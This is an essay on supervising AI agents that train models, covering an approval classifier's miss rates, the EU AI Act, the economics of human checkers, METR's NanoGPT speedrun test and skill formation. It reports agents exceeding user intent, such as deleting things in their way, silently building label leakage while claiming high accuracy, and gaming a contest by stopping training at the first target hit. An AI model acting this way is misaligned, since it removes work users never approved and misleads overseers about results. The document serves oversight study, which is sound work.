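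In auto mode, a second model handles most of these approvals. Actions that can't do much damage, such as reading a file, go through without a check. The second model gives every other action a quick yes or no, and reasons at length only about the ones it flags. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something.

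In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the system wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, such as deleting something the agent thought was in the way. With so few examples, the true figure could be between about 9% and 30%. The examples also came from cases where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

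In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement on having no checks, but no substitute for careful human review of important infrastructure. The better choice depends on whether the human reviewer would stay careful, which is hard to do over a job with thousands of actions.

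A better display can make careful review less tiring. Zhao and colleagues asked eight people questions about the records of long agent jobs, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. People took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, which visually separates the agent's reasoning, actions and results, compared with 145 seconds with the standard dashboard of the agent program Hermes. They were also more accurate with AgentGUI, at 93% compared with 80%, though one very low score with the Hermes dashboard accounts for part of that difference.

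At these speeds, fifteen questions take about 22 minutes instead of 36. But Zhao and colleagues wrote the questions and told participants where to find the relevant information, while someone reviewing a real job has to think of the questions. AgentGUI could help someone find which columns an agent used to make a label, but only a person or model that suspects leakage would look.

### Who has to answer for the result

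Even if AI became the better checker, some organisations would still have to appoint a person. The European Union's AI Act will require organisations that use systems it classes as high-risk to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*, online edition). They will also have to monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents.

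The developer must also make such oversight possible. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The law firm DLA Piper adds that they should be able to interrupt the system and override its output.

The duty depends on what a system is for, regardless of how much of it an agent built. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. The overnight training job would not count as high-risk by itself,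 but an employee-prediction model probably would if managers used it to decide whom to promote.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, moved the start date for these stand-alone uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

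Under the same regulation, organisations no longer have to ensure that all staff who work with AI understand it well enough. They need only take measures to support their staff's learning. High-risk systems must still have competent overseers, but the requirement doesn't specify how much competence is necessary or whether an overseer must know how to train a model. IAPP warns that putting a name on an organisational chart is not enough to show compliance.

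A duty of this kind can outlast any technical need for a human checker because it also makes someone accountable for the result. A rejected job applicant can ask a named person to explain the decision, and an employer can discipline that person for ignoring a warning. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, if a system causes harm and someone questions whether the organisation complied, it will matter how well the overseer followed the instructions for using the system. One designer in the study by Ma and colleagues said they would not hand over a whole task in one prompt if they had to present the result to leadership "and be responsible for it".

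The law cannot ensure that an overseer is attentive, and a person who approves 93% of requests without reading them may catch less than an AI checker would. An employer could reasonably have the AI check every decision and a person check those it flags, plus a random sample of the rest. Unless legislators change the Act, the employer will still need someone who understands the system well enough to overrule it, even if the AI checker outperforms all its staff.

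## What an expert supervisor is worth, and how new ones are trained

Where the law doesn't require a human overseer, an organisation has reason to keep one only if the person saves more than they cost. A supervisor deserves credit only for catching errors that cheaper checks would have missed, so it isn't enough that an agent's errors cost more than the supervisor, which was the fourth premise in the case for expertise.

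### The value of one more check

Suppose a company has run its automatic tests and AI reviews on a job and is deciding whether to pay a person to check it as well. The value of adding the person is

*p* × *d* × *L* − *c*,

where *p* is the chance of a serious error, *d* is the extra share of such errors that the person catches beyond the AI checks, *L* is the loss from an error that nobody catches, and *c* is the person's cost.

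Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run has a 5% chance of a serious error, that a person's check raises the share of such errors caught by 15 percentage points, and that a missed error wastes the full price of the run. On a $2 million run, the check is worth 0.05 × 0.15 × $2 million = $15,000 before subtracting the person's cost, enough to pay for 100 hours of work at $150 an hour. On a $500 run, it is worth $3.75, or 1.5 minutes of work at the same rate.

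| Change to the $2 million example | Value before the person's cost |
|---|---|
| None | $15,000 |
| Better agents cut the chance of an error to 1% | $3,000 |
| Better AI checks leave the person only 3 extra points | $3,000 |
| Both of these improvements | $600 |
| Saved checkpoints limit the loss to $100,000 | $750 |
| The faulty model does $20 million of harm after release | $150,000 |

The price of a run is often a poor guide to how much an error could cost. A hospital may rely on a model from a $500 run, and an error in shared code can spoil many cheap runs at once, as when a wrong data split spoiled 8,730 of Li's dashcam experiments. If a thousand $500 runs use the same scoring code, checking that code once is worth $3,750 on the same assumptions, although checking any single run is worth almost nothing.

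A reviewer can also do harm by stopping good runs. If the reviewer wrongly halts 2% of them and each halt costs $100,000, the average cost is 0.95 × 0.02 × $100,000 = $1,900 per run. Checking the $2 million run is still worthwhile, but this cost would more than cancel the $600 in the table.

The formula gives the value of adding a person, expert or not. If someone with a working knowledge of training would catch 12 of the 15 extra points, hiring an expert instead adds only 3 points, or $3,000. The modest gap between intermediate and expert users of Claude Code suggests that the added value of an expert may often be small.

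Supervisors also prevent errors, mainly by framing the task well. Suppose the AI checks catch 60% of errors, so the expected loss on the $2 million run is 0.05 × 0.4 × $2 million = $40,000. Better instructions that cut the chance of an error from 5% to 3% would reduce this loss to $24,000. They would save $16,000, slightly more than the final check, and may take only an hour to write. The final check would then be worth $9,000, because fewer errors would be left to find.

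The hardest number to obtain is *d*. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies review past work to see how well oversight caught errors, and say this would take more effort than the other oversight measures they recommend to companies. A company could also plant known faults in finished jobs and count how many the reviewer finds after the AI checks have missed them. With 100 planted faults, an estimate of 15 extra percentage points would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. That is precise enough to justify a reviewer on a $2 million run if the planted faults resemble real ones.

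### When faster agents make human time more valuable

Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster engineering can speed up research, also affects what a supervisor's time is worth. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*).

If 80% of the work becomes 100 times faster, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8. Infinitely fast agents would raise that only to 5.

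Suppose a project needs 80 days of engineering and 20 days of human decisions, with no overlap. If agents reduce the engineering to 0.8 days, the project takes 20.8 days instead of 100. A supervisor who can make the decisions in half the time saves ten days in either case, which is 10% of the original project and about 48% of the shorter one. If each finished project earns $100,000 and the team can start another immediately, those ten days are worth $10,000 without agents and about $48,000 with them.

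This effect can continue as agents make more of the decisions. If they make half of them, also 100 times faster, the project takes 10.9 days and the person's remaining ten days matter even more. But if agents take over the other half, the project takes one day and the person adds nothing. The value of human time can therefore keep rising until shortly before it falls to zero, so high pay for supervisors is a poor guide to how long the job will last.

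The rise can also stop earlier. If the team has only enough GPUs for one project every twenty days, faster decisions save it less than a day. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that some bottlenecks become visible only after others are removed, as happened with energy infrastructure for data centres. The team may also run out of projects worth $100,000. And when trials are cheap, the team can have agents test twenty ideas rather than pay someone to choose the best one, as in the overnight job.

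### Experts who handle the exceptions

In Amdahl's law, the human part of the work is fixed, but companies can reorganise who does what. In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano described firms as knowledge hierarchies, in which workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest to someone who knows more. This keeps routine work away from the experts. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924 that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions."

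Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI agents to this model. An agent with knowledge *a* solves a share *a* of its problems and asks an expert about the others. Each request takes the expert a fraction *h* of the time that the agent spends on a problem, so one expert can support

*n* = 1 ÷ (*h*(1 − *a*))

agents. An expert with knowledge *z* raises each agent's share of solved problems from *a* to *z*. An agent's computing power costs as much as the agent could produce alone, so the expert earns the difference, *n*(*z* − *a*). The following table uses an invented value of 0.1 for *h*. It measures pay in units of what someone who solved every problem would produce alone.

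| Problems that agents solve alone | Agents per expert | Pay of an expert who solves 95% | Pay of an expert who solves all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25 | 8.75 | 10 |
| 80% | 50 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 90% | 100 | 5 | 10 |

As agents improve, each expert can support more of them but adds less to each. The expert who solves 95% of problems earns less and less, though still far more than the 0.95 they would produce alone. Applied to training engineers, the model predicts that a few exceptional people will direct very large numbers of agents, while those only slightly better than the agents will lose much of their advantage.

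In the model, an engineer who knows exactly as much as an agent always loses income. Some other people move up to handling exceptions if agents are as good as ordinary workers, but if agents are as good as experts, the weaker experts move down to routine work. Engineers who train models could experience both, since agents already tune small models better than some experts but do poorly on open research questions.

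The model assumes that agents can detect when they need help, which is often false. An agent that builds label leakage into a notebook reports high accuracy and does not ask for help. If the expert must check every problem to find such silent errors, *n* falls to 1 ÷ *h*, or ten agents, however capable they are. With agents that solve 80% of problems, the first expert's pay would drop from 7.5 to 1.5. A test that exposes silent errors is therefore valuable partly because it lets one expert supervise many more agents.

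The model also places all knowledge on one scale, so an expert knows everything an agent does. *The Turing Valley* (2024) instead gives people and AI two kinds of knowledge each. Suppose these are programming and subject knowledge, and a problem's difficulty in one is independent of its difficulty in the other. An agent that can handle the programming in 90% of problems and the subject matter in 40% solves 36% of them. A person who can handle 30% and 80% solves 24%. If they combine their knowledge fully, they solve 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, including many problems that neither could solve alone. A supervisor can therefore be useful even if they know much less about code than the agent does. This fits the evidence that knowledge of the task matters more than programming skill in ordinary software work.

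### Losing the routine part of the job or the expert part

Whether agents make training engineers scarcer or more common may depend on which of the engineers' tasks disappear. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two American occupations that computers changed greatly. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, so their job came to require more expertise. Inventory clerks lost some of their more skilled tasks, such as checking records and computing prices, and were left with counting and stocking.

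Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly wage rose from about $13 to $18 after inflation. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their wage fell from about $14 to $12. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. Pay rises when a job loses its easy tasks, because fewer people are qualified for what remains, and falls when a job loses its hard tasks, because more people can do it. MIT Sloan gives the example of taxi drivers, who no longer needed to know the streets once they had GPS.

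Agents have taken over much of training engineers' routine work, such as launching runs and writing code, but also some of their expert work, such as choosing learning rates and tracing faults through a cluster. The theory predicts fewer, better-paid engineers if the remaining work is mostly framing tasks and spotting implausible results. If it is mostly passing on goals and approving repairs, the theory predicts more supervisors with lower pay, many of them from other fields.

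Pay and employment together should therefore reveal more than either alone. If both fell, the most likely explanation would be that companies needed less human work of any kind. The theory leaves out this possibility by assuming that people must still do the remaining tasks. Even the pattern for accounting clerks could have another explanation, since Autor and Thompson acknowledge that faster clerks may have met all the demand for bookkeeping.

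### How much agents can do before people are cheaper

METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon in July 2026 to compare the cost of agents and people directly. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more with a smaller budget, and the person achieves more with a larger one.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. To estimate how much human work this progress takes, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 140 hours and added up to a 9.8% speed-up. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised those estimates to match the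 interviews. Using both methods, METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR then ran six AI models for up to five days and $10,000 each, starting from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached about 1%.

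| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizon changes enormously with the assumed cost of human work, so the dollar figures are much less reliable than the finding that agents progress quickly and then slow down. METR probably underestimated the human cost, because it left out the research papers that contributors drew on and much of their thinking time. It also counted GPU time for agents but not for people, and GPU time made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. Both choices make agents look worse. Newer models could also change the results, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*.

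The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes made by the two best models and would have accepted about 70% of them. Those acceptable changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change stopped training as soon as the loss first reached the target. Repeating the runs was enough to remove lucky results, but rejecting changes that worked only for this exact target required someone who understood the contest. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models.

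These results suggest using agents first and bringing in an expert when progress slows. METR similarly recommends switching from agents to people once an extra dollar gains more when spent on people. But its experiment compared agents working alone with people's past work, so it doesn't show what an expert directing agents could achieve. One contributor said "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", which suggests that an expert with good ideas and a team of agents might do better than either alone.

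### Automation and the practice that supervisors need

Today's expert supervisors mostly learned by doing the work that agents now do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem this creates in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plant operators. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Operators get little practice during normal operation, yet the failures they have to handle demand more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant can rely on skills they gained from running it by hand, which later operators won't have.

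Karpathy, who had tuned models by hand for years, could tell that his agent's discoveries were ordinary. An engineer who starts work today may never tune a model by hand. Whether that matters depends on how well people can learn the same things while working with AI. Several recent trials have tested this.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 experienced Python users complete two short tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could ask an assistant running on GPT-4o for help, including for finished code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and showed no statistically significant gain in speed on the tasks. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor needs most. Shen and Tamkin think it was largest there because people without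 the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite with 211 undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later.

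The results most likely differ because the participants had different goals. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, while Contractor and Reyes told the students that their main task was to learn and rewarded good results. The tests also measured different things, since knowing facts about gene editing is quite different from finding a bug. An engineer's situation is closer to the programmers' when there is a deadline and to the students' when an afternoon is set aside for study.

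How people used the AI also seems to matter. Seven of Shen and Tamkin's participants asked only conceptual questions and averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the better learners may have asked better questions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial that avoided this problem by assigning about a thousand high-school students to practise mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or with no AI. Ordinary GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and did not detectably harm exam scores.

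Good work with AI is weak evidence that someone has learned to do the work without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people scored higher with AI than they did later without it. A manager who promotes junior engineers based on their agents' output could end up with supervisors who can't tell when that output is wrong.

These trials tested how people gain skills, not whether experts lose them, and none followed people through years of supervising agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less thought from the user. Some evidence also suggests that experts learn more from AI than novices do. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later work without it, but not junior lawyers' work.

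### Who pays for the training

Companies have long been reluctant to pay for training in general skills, because a rival can hire the worker afterwards. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains how junior work helped fund this training. A law firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts, and those fees covered the lawyer's training as it happened. If an agent reviews the contracts, the firm has to fund the training another way.

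In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) examine when training would still be profitable. They divide what a fully trained person can produce with AI by what the AI can produce alone. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, apprenticeships are at least as profitable as before AI. Below that, training gets shorter and may stop. For example, if an agent alone produces $100,000 of work a year and a trained engineer with agents produces $400,000, the ratio is 4, which is above the threshold. If better agents produce $200,000 alone and the engineer's figure stays the same, the ratio falls to 2, which is below it. The exact threshold comes from a simplified model, and a later version of the paper defines the ratio differently. But the example shows why training can become less profitable even if trained engineers remain just as productive.

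Junior engineers might also keep their jobs but learn from worse teachers. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) examines skills that are hard to write down and that people learn by working beside an expert. In its account, when automation lets the best experts manage with fewer juniors, some juniors move to weaker mentors and later become weaker mentors themselves. Output rises at first, then grows more slowly. The opposite happens if automation saves the best experts enough time to take on more juniors. Mirendil's single researcher, who trained a model with agents doing nearly all the coding, is an extreme example of an expert who no longer needs juniors to do the work.

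Hiring data are consistent with some loss of junior work. Ide cites several studies in which younger workers' employment did worse than older workers' in occupations more exposed to AI. Ide and Talamàs cite an analysis which found that advertisements for entry-level office jobs fell markedly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while those for executives increased. But interest rates had also risen sharply in 2022, and many technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The studies also cover many occupations rather than focusing on training engineers, and they don't show where juniors who weren't hired went or what they learned there.

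### Learning from agents, and how much skill is enough

Agents may replace some of the teaching as well as the practice. An agent can explain a loss curve at any hour, and more times than a senior engineer would, and researchers at OpenAI already ask agents many technical questions they once asked colleagues. The students' better test scores, and the good results of the mathematics students who were given hints, show that AI can teach people when they use it to understand something.

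A company could build on this by giving junior engineers the records of old runs that failed. They would write down their own diagnosis before seeing the agent's, then ask the agent to explain any difference. This would give them practice on rare failures, which even an engineer who works by hand might see only once a year. It would work less well for teaching research judgment, because it can take months to learn whether an idea was good, and agents are poor at judging ideas.

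Most supervisors may not need deep expertise. If working knowledge is enough to catch most errors, companies need many people with a few months' training and only a few experts, who write the runbooks and tests and handle the failures these don't cover. But those experts still need to be trained, and Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly to them because they handle failures that nobody has practised.

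Keeping up such skills need not cost much. Suppose an engineer costs $300,000 a year and spends a tenth of their time working without agents. Even if that time produces nothing else, it costs $30,000 a year. In the earlier example, checking a $2 million run was worth $15,000, so the engineer would repay the cost by checking two such runs a year. If better AI checks cut that value to $3,000, it would take ten runs.

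Training an expert takes years, though, and nobody knows how good AI checks will be by then. A company that trains engineers now may no longer need them once they are trained, or may lose them to a competitor. If it waits, it can try to hire experts later, but there will be few to hire if its competitors have waited too.
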